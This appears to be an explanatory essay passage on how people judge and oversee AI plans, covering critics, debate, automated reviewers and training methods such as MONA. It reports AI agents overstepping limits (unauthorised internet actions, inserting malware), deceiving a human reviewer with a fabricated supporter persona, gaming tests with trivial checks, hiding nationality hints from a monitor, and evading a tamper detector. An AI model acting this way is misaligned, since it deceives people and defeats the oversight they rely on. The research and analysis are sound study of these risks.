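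The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour more agreeable responses. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

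OpenAI had also asked people to judge the model before releasing it. A trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked it, and most of the automated tests looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style, and none named sycophancy as the problem. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the model.

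OpenAI later said it was wrong to release the model despite the testers' objection. The users who liked it outnumbered the testers, but that was a poor reason to side with them, because each user judged whether an answer was pleasant to receive, while the testers judged how the model behaved in general. The testers' objection was also vague, which made it easy to overrule. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

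These accounts come from OpenAI, which was describing its own mistake and called its explanation an early assessment. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if 2% of them were vulnerable in the sense used in the simulated experiment, that would be ten million people.

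### Fake supporters

An AI can have a reason to influence its judges even if nobody trains it on their approval, because it may need their permission to pursue some other goal. This situation arose in July 2026 during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a machine in the challenge. The agent needed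 approval for its code from the project's maintainer, the developer who decides which changes to accept.

The first person to object was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that he posted a warning that the proposed change contained hidden malware. The agent replied that the change was harmless. It altered the code and, when pressed, claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to claim that she had independently reviewed the change and to urge the maintainer to accept it.

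Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help him evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons. AISI found no evidence that the agent's actions caused any real-world harm.

A single human objection worked here, even though the visible opinions were two to one in favour of the malicious code. Suppose the maintainer had treated all three accounts as independent reviewers, each as accurate as the participants in Yan's experiment. Demir's objection would multiply the odds of harm by about 10, but each approval would multiply them by 0.43, so the three verdicts together would less than double the odds. Disregarding the two accounts that belong to the agent returns the factor to 10. A majority vote would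 have accepted the code. Letting any objection stop a change would prevent invented supporters from outvoting a real objector, but it would also let anyone block a harmless change by inventing an objector.

Demir's objection was so valuable because other people could check it. He said what was wrong with the code and where, so the maintainer did not have to decide whom to trust. A general feeling that the change was suspicious would have been much harder to defend against two confident and detailed replies.

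Researchers disagree about how to interpret the incident. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some attempts, faulty instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in attempts where they had what they needed. AISI can't tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people asked an AI system to hack and it did, and that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, even though they have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

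Mitchell's point bears on who was responsible, but it is less reassuring about human oversight. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it came up with a false reviewer on its own when a real one objected. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Demir was a volunteer who happened to look at the project that week.

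### When the judge's preferences change

Demir doubted himself for a while, but he still wanted to keep malware out of the project. A deeper kind of influence would change what people want. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering", which they think better suits deep and lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. They draw on other 2024 work by Carroll and colleagues on AI systems that can influence the preferences they are supposed to serve.

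Suppose the hospital's staff rate keeping the old scans at 6 and deleting them at 2. For a year, the agent sends them weekly reports on the cost of storage and never mentions a case in which an old scan was useful. By the end, they rate keeping the scans at 1 and deleting them at 9. An agent that maximises their final satisfaction will send the reports and delete the scans, because 9 is more than 6. The staff would have objected to this plan at the start of the year and would approve of it at the end. Both times, they could be sincere and well informed about what the plan does.

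People often change their minds for good reasons, so their earlier verdict on a plan should not be the only one that counts, even though the agent produced the later one. The paediatricians of 1970 would have objected to a plan to lay babies on their backs to sleep, but would have approved it after spending a year reading later studies. An AI that had to satisfy their original views could never have helped them correct a deadly mistake.

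Counting only the later verdict has the opposite fault, because it rewards the AI for producing judges who are easy to please. Requiring both verdicts to be favourable would prevent some manipulation but also block the plan to lay babies on their backs. Adding up satisfaction over time does not solve the problem either, because if the staff will live with their new preferences for ten years, those years will outweigh the one in which they would have objected.

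A more promising idea is to ask people in advance whether they would accept an influence. The paediatricians would probably have agreed to read new studies, knowing that these might change their minds. The hospital's staff would probably have refused a year of one-sided reports if someone had told them the purpose. People would then judge how the AI may change their views before it does so, and judge the plan afterwards. However, this works only if somebody can describe the influence beforehand. If the change is gradual, there may be no obvious moment to ask, and an AI could also influence how people answer.

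Williams and colleagues, citing Carroll's earlier work, doubt that any existing proposal is enough to prevent harmful influence without unrealistic assumptions. The hospital could at least look for signs of such influence by showing the plan to doctors who have never dealt with the agent. If these doctors object to a plan that the agent's regular users approve, either the regular users have learned something or the agent has weakened their concern for old scans. The hospital would have to ask both groups for their reasons to find out which.

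## AI assistance for people judging plans

Demir, the student who found malware in a proposed code change, asked an AI chatbot to help him check his suspicion. Such help could raise the hit rate of judges who are short of time or knowledge, because checking a specific warning is usually easier than finding the problem. An AI can list a plan's flaws, argue against another AI in front of the judge, or review the routine cases itself and pass only the doubtful ones to the judge.

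### Critics

A critic reads the task and the agent's plan and lists possible flaws. The person reads the list alongside the plan, checks the flaws that look serious, and then approves or objects. At the hospital, the critic might point out that the plan doesn't mention a second copy of the scans, and a staff member could phone the archive to find out whether one exists.

In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked people to look for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another person had deliberately hidden. People working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and people who also saw up to eight criticisms from a language model found it 45% of the time. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with assistance valid, against 73%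 of those made without it, which suggests that people weren't simply accepting every criticism from the model. However, the models seemed able to detect some flaws that their criticisms didn't mention, so the absence of a criticism could be misleading.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model that criticizes computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated criticisms of the altered code. CriticGPT learned to write criticisms that they would rate highly. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code alone, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews were more thorough than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT. They did reduce false alarms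 by deleting some of the nonexistent bugs it had reported.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second contractors who saw no criticisms. Part of this gap arises because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers, and some contractors may have believed incorrect criticisms.

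A critic can make people's objections stronger or weaker evidence of harm, depending on how they handle its mistakes. Suppose a judge working alone objects to 13.6% of harmful plans and 3% of harmless ones, matching the hit and false alarm rates of Anthropic's testers. Suppose also that a critic warns about 80% of harmful plans and 20% of harmless ones, and that the judge objects after 70% of the correct warnings and 15% of the false ones (these last four figures are invented). If the judge behaves as before when there is no warning, the hit rate rises to 59% and the false alarm rate to 5.4%, for a likelihood ratio of about 11. But if the judge also accepts 70% of the false warnings, the false alarm rate is 16% and the likelihood ratio is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for the judge alone. Each objection is then weaker evidence of harm than it would be without the critic, even though the judge catches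 more harmful plans.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two AIs receive the same question and defend opposite answers over several rounds. A judge reads the exchange and decides which is right. For a plan, one AI would argue that it is safe and the other that it is harmful. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not have found the flaw alone will recognise it once the opposing AI points it out.

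*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from the first debate experiments. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In a 2024 study with AI judges, debate without this advantage did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

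More recent experiments have tested people who start out with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half of them were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions. With a single adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

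The single adviser often talked judges out of correct answers, and it was only somewhat more persuasive when it was right. It changed the judge's mind in 75% of sessions where it was right and the judge had started out wrong, and in 51% of sessions where it was wrong and the judge had started out right.

Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on little-known developments in science and technology, with 507 people across five experiments. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight given to the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise it further. More confident participants were more often right. In a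 larger pool of participants who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

If people were equally good at recognising true and false claims, an accuracy of 57.6% would give their objection a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, and 65.3% would give 1.9. The questions were deliberately hard, and verdicts before the debate were slightly less accurate than chance, so debate did improve them. But a hospital would need much stronger evidence to conclude that a plan was harmful.

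The single adviser in both experiments was designed to be wrong about half the time. A real assistant is right more often, which makes it more sensible to trust and its mistakes harder to catch. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested such an assistant with 192 people, who each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question a language model that they knew was usually right, and it was right on three of the four questions. They answered 71% correctly, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers.

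Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not clearly improve their overall accuracy. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. In a second experiment, people became more confident in a model's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people with an AI's help had done better than either the AI alone or people alone. They concluded that part of this success probably came from knowledge that some participants already had and the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

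Following a debate also takes a lot of effort, and the debate can only cover points that at least one of the debaters thinks of. If neither AI knows that doctors compare new scans with ten-year-old ones, the hospital's staff will read a well-argued exchange about storage costs that never mentions this use of the old scans. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of protocol in production.

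### Passing on the doubtful cases

A filter spares people from reading every plan. An AI judges each case and reports how confident it is. If its confidence is above a cut-off, its verdict stands, and otherwise a person decides. Compared with using the AI alone,

gain in accuracy = share of cases passed on × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them)

People only need to judge better than the AI on the cases it refers to them, even if they are less accurate overall. This requires the AI to have low confidence on the cases that people would judge better.

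In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that fact-checking was more accurate when people judged the sentences an AI was least sure about. The AI, which had a search engine, judged 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers 50 times each, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Passing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

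The researchers then tried nine kinds of help for people judging the doubtful sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many of these raters had done the task before. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. A one-round debate didn't help, perhaps because it doubled the text and people ignored it.

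The benefit of assistance didn't last. In a later round, practice had raised the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%, counting each rating separately. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing people the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Rishub Jain, who co-led that study, also led a broader one with a less encouraging result, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people answered them, and GPT-5-mini answered each one 20 times. The researchers first corrected the confidence that people and the AI reported. For example, if the AI was right on only 70% of the questions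 where it claimed 90% confidence, the correction would lower that 90% to 70%. They set the correction and the cut-offs on 40% of the questions and tested the combination of people and AI on the rest, leaving out one source that the AI had almost mastered.

The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions, people on 49.9%, and the best combination on 69.3%. The combination got about four more questions right than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

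| Study | Task | People alone | AI alone | People and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Jain and colleagues | Checking facts | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% with quotations |
| Xu and colleagues | Mixed, including deception | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The formula above helps explain the difference from the fact-checking study. On the test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 28.4% of the time, so handing all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. Across the whole set, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. On the deception questions, which are closest to judging a harmful plan, the AI's confidence gave no indication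 of whether it was right.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but most of the gain came on questions the AI had answered correctly. Another method broke each question into smaller ones and gave people the uncertain parts. It failed on deception because the smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

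The participants were not experts, and the AI was a single small model, so specialists might do better. Still, the results count against one reason Jain and colleagues gave in 2025 for keeping people involved, which is that people may retain abilities that AIs lack. Their other reasons don't depend on people being more accurate. They argue that human values change and that an AI can't know what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. They also point out that a capable AI reviewer might sabotage the review, and that societies have much more experience guarding against untrustworthy people than against untrustworthy AIs.

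### Automated reviewers in coding agents

Coding agents now use filters of this kind, although the AI reviewer makes nearly all the decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's Codex. Most of the coding agent's actions run in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where they can do little damage. A second agent reviews any action that would go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied 7. The coding agent found a safer way to proceed in 4 of those cases, so the user had to decide 3 times instead of 720.

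Anthropic's auto mode uses two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that might be dangerous, and a slower one reconsiders each block and lifts most of them. If a block stands, the agent looks for a safer approach, and the system calls in a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. The table applies both companies' figures to a case where one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a block | Chance of harm after a block |
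|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 11 | 1% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | about 200 | 17% |
| OpenAI | 90.3% | 0.9% | about 100 | 9% |

Anthropic measured its false alarm rate on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, and its hit rate on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true hit rate of the two stages together could be from about 70% to 91%. OpenAI's hit rate comes from artificial cases of an overeager agent, and its false alarm rate is the share of requests that the reviewer denied although users had approved them. The two companies' rows are therefore only roughly comparable. Even so, a block from either full system is far stronger evidence than an objection from someone clicking through prompts.

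Users never see the dangerous actions that the reviewer approves, so they can't raise the hit rate. They can only lower it, by approving actions that the reviewer rightly blocked. If every block went to a person with the testers' hit rate of 13.6%, the combined hit rate of Anthropic's system would fall from 83% to 11%. Someone who sees three warnings instead of 720 may well read them more carefully, but neither company reports a test of this. Both companies send the denial back to the agent first, which at least avoids asking a person for a hurried approval each time.

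### Shared blind spots and persuasive mistakes

An AI assistant can fail on exactly the plans where people need its help. Suppose the same model writes and criticises a hospital's plans. While drafting, it will drop many ideas it recognises as harmful, so the harmful plans that reach the staff will disproportionately be ones whose harm it can't recognise. It may therefore find a much larger share of the flaws researchers plant than of its own mistakes. Saunders and colleagues found that their larger models were better at finding flaws in their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise, which gives some reason for hope.

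*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment that illustrates a blind spot in AI review. Claude found all five textbook programming bugs in every run, but its detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, and in all five reviews Claude criticized something else and declared the method correct. Someone who treated those matching reviews as five independent opinions would have been badly misled. Using a panel of four models from three families did not remove the problem, because some models still missed some bugs entirely.

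In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on which proposal they saw first. The task at the hospital would be harder because real plans don't come with a version without the flaw for comparison.

Even a good AI critic can lead panel members to make similar errors, which reduces the benefit of asking several people. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who rated a research paper from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, but a shared critique could plausibly have this effect, and a manager might mistake the resulting agreement for independent confirmation.

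The persuasion problem is better documented. People have accepted an AI's mistakes when they had a single adviser, saw a verdict or were given a suggested answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety strategy, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a convincing explanation may always defer to the AI, which would make the human check pointless. A tidy account of an agent's process can also lead people to accept its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who wrongly accepted an agent's answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Among three kinds of summary of the agent's work, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements.

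Assistants should therefore probably show people evidence that they can check, and withhold their own verdicts until people have recorded theirs. Limiting the information the assistant gets from the planner also helps. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes can't tell where the agent got a piece of information, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

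### What the human verdict still adds

When an assistant detects more than a person does, the person's objection is useful evidence only if it adds information to the assistant's verdict. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed, so once the classifier has allowed a command, their objection has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 instead of 4.5. A hurried person therefore adds little as a second check for obviously dangerous commands.

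People can help more when harm depends on what they want or have agreed to. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewer let through and found that it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" some work, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A more capable reviewer might guess better, but the user knows what they meant, just as the radiologist knows that a patient's treatment depends on an old scan. A filter that refers only technically suspicious cases to people will miss both cases, so it should also refer those where permission is unclear or where someone outside the conversation may know something relevant.

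Software teams seem to be moving in this direction. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study with 2,590 survey responses at a large company, found that human reviewers were shifting their attention to a program's design and purpose. Using AI for reviews was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code, so it hadn't obviously freed time for this work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that over 95% of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked for explanations and shared knowledge. Projects adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, significantly less than the share of people's suggestions they adopted.

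An AI might eventually predict a panel's verdict on a plan, which would let the hospital skip the meeting. But somebody would have to keep comparing the predictions with real verdicts as people's views changed. An AI meant to detect harm would need the same checks. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

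Checking the assistant is also becoming difficult. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One thought a criticism seemed correct but hadn't read enough of the code to be certain, and another checked a criticism by asking a different AI. Rechecking random approvals would be slow too. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one in 5,900 of the actions Anthropic's full system approves would be dangerous, so a careful person could work for weeks without finding a mistake. Planting canaries is much quicker, but it tests only for dangers somebody has already thought of.

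## Training methods that reduce the incentive to game approval

When a panel objects to some of an agent's plans, the developer will want to train the agent to stop proposing them. But training on the panel's verdicts rewards the agent both for proposing fewer harmful plans and for making harmful plans look harmless, because either change draws fewer objections.

### Wearing out the alarm

Suppose that 20 of the hospital agent's 1,000 plans are harmful, and that the panel reviews every plan and stops 16 of the 20. If training on the panel's verdicts works perfectly, the agent stops proposing those 16. The other four still get through, so the hospital is no safer, though it has fewer objections to handle. If training instead teaches the agent to disguise the 16, all 20 get through. So when a panel already reviews every plan, training on its verdicts can add little safety and could make the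 hospital much less safe. The case for training is stronger when people can read only a few plans, because the agent may then avoid similar harms in plans that nobody reads.

Experiments have shown that penalising detected misbehaviour can teach an AI to conceal it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, measured how this affects a detector. Their agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world that stored its score as the distance between two blocks. The agent could raise its score by moving the blocks, and after ordinary reinforcement learning it did so in 78% of episodes. The researchers then trained a detector, which caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had never trained against it.

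Uesato and colleagues next trained a new agent with a penalty for any tampering the detector caught. This agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and did so undetected in 46% of all episodes, so the detector caught only about 45% of the episodes with tampering, down from 100%. They warn that developers who see detected tampering decline during training may wrongly conclude that the agent has stopped tampering.

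### Keeping some verdicts out of training

A developer can keep human disapproval useful as a warning sign by dividing the judges into two panels. The agent trains on one panel's verdicts, and the developer uses the verdicts of the other, the reserve panel, only to help decide whether to release the agent. Uesato and colleagues describe using their detector in a similar way, by refusing to deploy any agent that it catches tampering. They also describe Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering AI that never trains on an answer its human supervisor has seen. Such an AI gets no reward for writing answers that influence the supervisor.

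Comparing the two panels can reveal gaming. Suppose both object to 14% of plans before training. If the training panel's rate falls to 2% while the reserve panel's stays near 14%, the agent has probably learned the habits of particular judges. If both rates fall to 2%, the agent may have become safer, or it may have learned to exploit a weakness that both panels share. To distinguish these two cases, the reserve judges need some advantage over the training panel, such as more time, access to the archive itself, or a different professional background, so choosing them at random from the same staff would not be enough.

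A reserve panel also becomes less reliable with use, though more slowly. If a misaligned model has a 10% chance of getting past the panel, and a developer submits ten such models, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. The problem is worse if the developer adjusts the training to fix each failure, because the panel's verdicts then influence the model after all. The developer should at least record how many models the panel has rejected, since a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

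The reserve panel's work doesn't improve the agent, so a developer with few judges will be tempted to train on all of their verdicts. This is one reason to look for training methods that make gaming approval less rewarding.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's approval-directed agent, the oldest of these designs, takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate most highly on reflection. In the Arbital version of the essay, Christiano expects such an agent not to try to manipulate the ratings, because it judges each action by the rating that action would receive, not by its effect on later ratings.

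At the hospital, an agent that maximizes total approval over the year would send the staff a soothing message on Monday if this made them approve its plan on Tuesday. An approval-directed agent would decide whether to send the message based on how the staff would rate the message itself if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think, and they would presumably rate it badly.

Christiano's guarantee, which is informal, is that the agent acts only in ways that look good both to it and to its overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions. If it played chess for a poor player, it would choose moves that the player thinks are good. But it could rely on the judgement the player would reach after hours of thought about every move, which would make it considerably better than the player is in a real game.

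Christiano also expects the design's failures to be mild. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, the agent would act carelessly and the overseer would soon notice, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake. This argument seems less convincing when the overseer gives high ratings to harmful actions because they are hard to understand. An agent that searches for the highest rating may find those actions. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, so that it never looks for errors in the ratings. He was unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent agent without some goal-directed behaviour inside it, and called this probably the most important question for further research.

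### A second AI that challenges proposals

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure that programmers could write as code. The procedure uses two learning systems, A and B.

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases, the system carries it out at once.
2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B stays silent, the action goes ahead and B scores 0.
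3. If B challenges, a human operator examines the proposal with the help of other AI agents of the same kind. A scores +1 if the proposal seems good and −1 if it doesn't. B scores +1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
4. The system drops the challenged action, and A proposes another.

This procedure is a way to train A, but it would be poor at detecting harmful proposals because it almost never triggers a review. A harmful proposal from a badly trained A has at least a 99% chance of going ahead. Christiano makes the operator's AI assistants more cautious by giving B a chance to challenge everything they do.

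B expects to gain from challenging a plan only if it thinks the operator is more than 50% likely to judge the challenge appropriate. If the operator judges challenges appropriate only when the plan is harmful, B does better by staying silent about a plan with a 40% chance of killing patients. The operator therefore has to reward challenges to any plan that was worth checking, even if the plan turns out to be harmless.

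The procedure assumes that A can explain its proposals nearly as well as it can choose them, and that the operator and assistants can tell a good explanation from a bad one. It also assumes that A can't corrupt the review. If A deceives the operator, B or another assistant may expose the lie. But if A threatens the operator or takes over the operator's computer, the operator may register approval without consulting anyone. Christiano once proposed passing every output through a slightly less intelligent filter first, but dropped the idea because A and B might find ways to communicate with the filter, which he said might be a bad omen.

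### How robust predicted approval is

In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that agents of this kind can tolerate large errors in their model of people. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of its users to predict that they would not approve of being killed. If its model is even roughly right, it will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will gradually correct the remaining errors.

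In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky objects that the AI might learn the wrong general rule from people's approval. It could conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of benefit, get the measure slightly wrong, and then kill its users because its version of the measure favours this. Christiano replies that any person would find the prediction that users would approve of this comically bad. He thinks the important question is how hard it would be for an AI to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain.

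Ryan Carey, who devised the sign-error example, argues in the comments that Christiano's reasoning holds for actions similar to those people take, but that an AI searching for the best possible action may end up with one unlike anything in its experience. Suppose its predictor mistakenly gives the highest rating to one harmful plan in every 10,000. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan, while one that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one and will prefer it to a merely good plan.

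Carey's point seems to deserve more weight than Christiano's reply gives it, because predictions can be accurate for nearly every plan and still be wrong about the one the agent chooses. The point also suggests that limiting how hard the agent searches would be a partial remedy.

### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit the search in a particular way. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes how an agent gets credit for what it does:

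ordinary training: credit for an action = reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: credit for an action = reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the result. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. In an AXRP podcast interview (2025), co-author David Lindner explains that if the overseer doesn't understand how a trick would work, training does not by default encourage the steps that prepare for it.

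Farquhar and colleagues test MONA in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. If the direct route takes 10 moves, it scores 0.90. If blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole takes 30 moves, it scores 1.70, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the push that blocks the camera earns no reward at the time, and an overseer who expects the agent to deliver one box rates it below a push towards the hole. The MONA agent did not learn to block the camera, while agents that optimised over more steps did.

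The general result, Theorem 3.1, states that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control only its current situation, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later ones. MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

#### Hidden hints about nationality

In one of the three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

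After ordinary training, the agent made better decisions than it should have been able to make without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet it received almost no penalties. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One Welsh teacher had $355 a year left after expenses, and the agent presented this as a good sign. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned that the same finances left "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality in other applications, the agent's decisions changed too.

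The MONA agent trained on the same rewards and scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality. Changing the nationality had no effect on the agent. Training did not reward its summaries for helping with the later decision, so it had no incentive to put hints in them.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinarily trained agent still hid it. The penalty therefore does not explain the concealment here. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding outcomes can teach an AI to pass hidden messages to itself, but it does little to show that monitoring causes this.

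In the third experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The ordinarily trained agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set that the researchers had kept out of training, so comparing the agents only on their own tests would have favored the one that cheated.

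#### Approval has to come before the outcome

The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The MONA agent again learned to hint at nationality through its tone, because the hints influenced the copy's decisions.

A hospital that used MONA would have to ask its staff whether a step looks useful before they see its results. This conflicts with RLHS, which shows people a simulated outcome before they rate an answer so that they don't reward a pleasant falsehood. Hindsight helps people catch a single misleading answer, but it can also reward an agent for preparing a harm over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight, combined with other protection against misleading answers.

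Relying on better forecasters can also bring the problem back. If the overseer based approval on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden hints, correctly predict that the agent would score well, and push the price up. The overseer would then reward the hints without knowing they existed.

#### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

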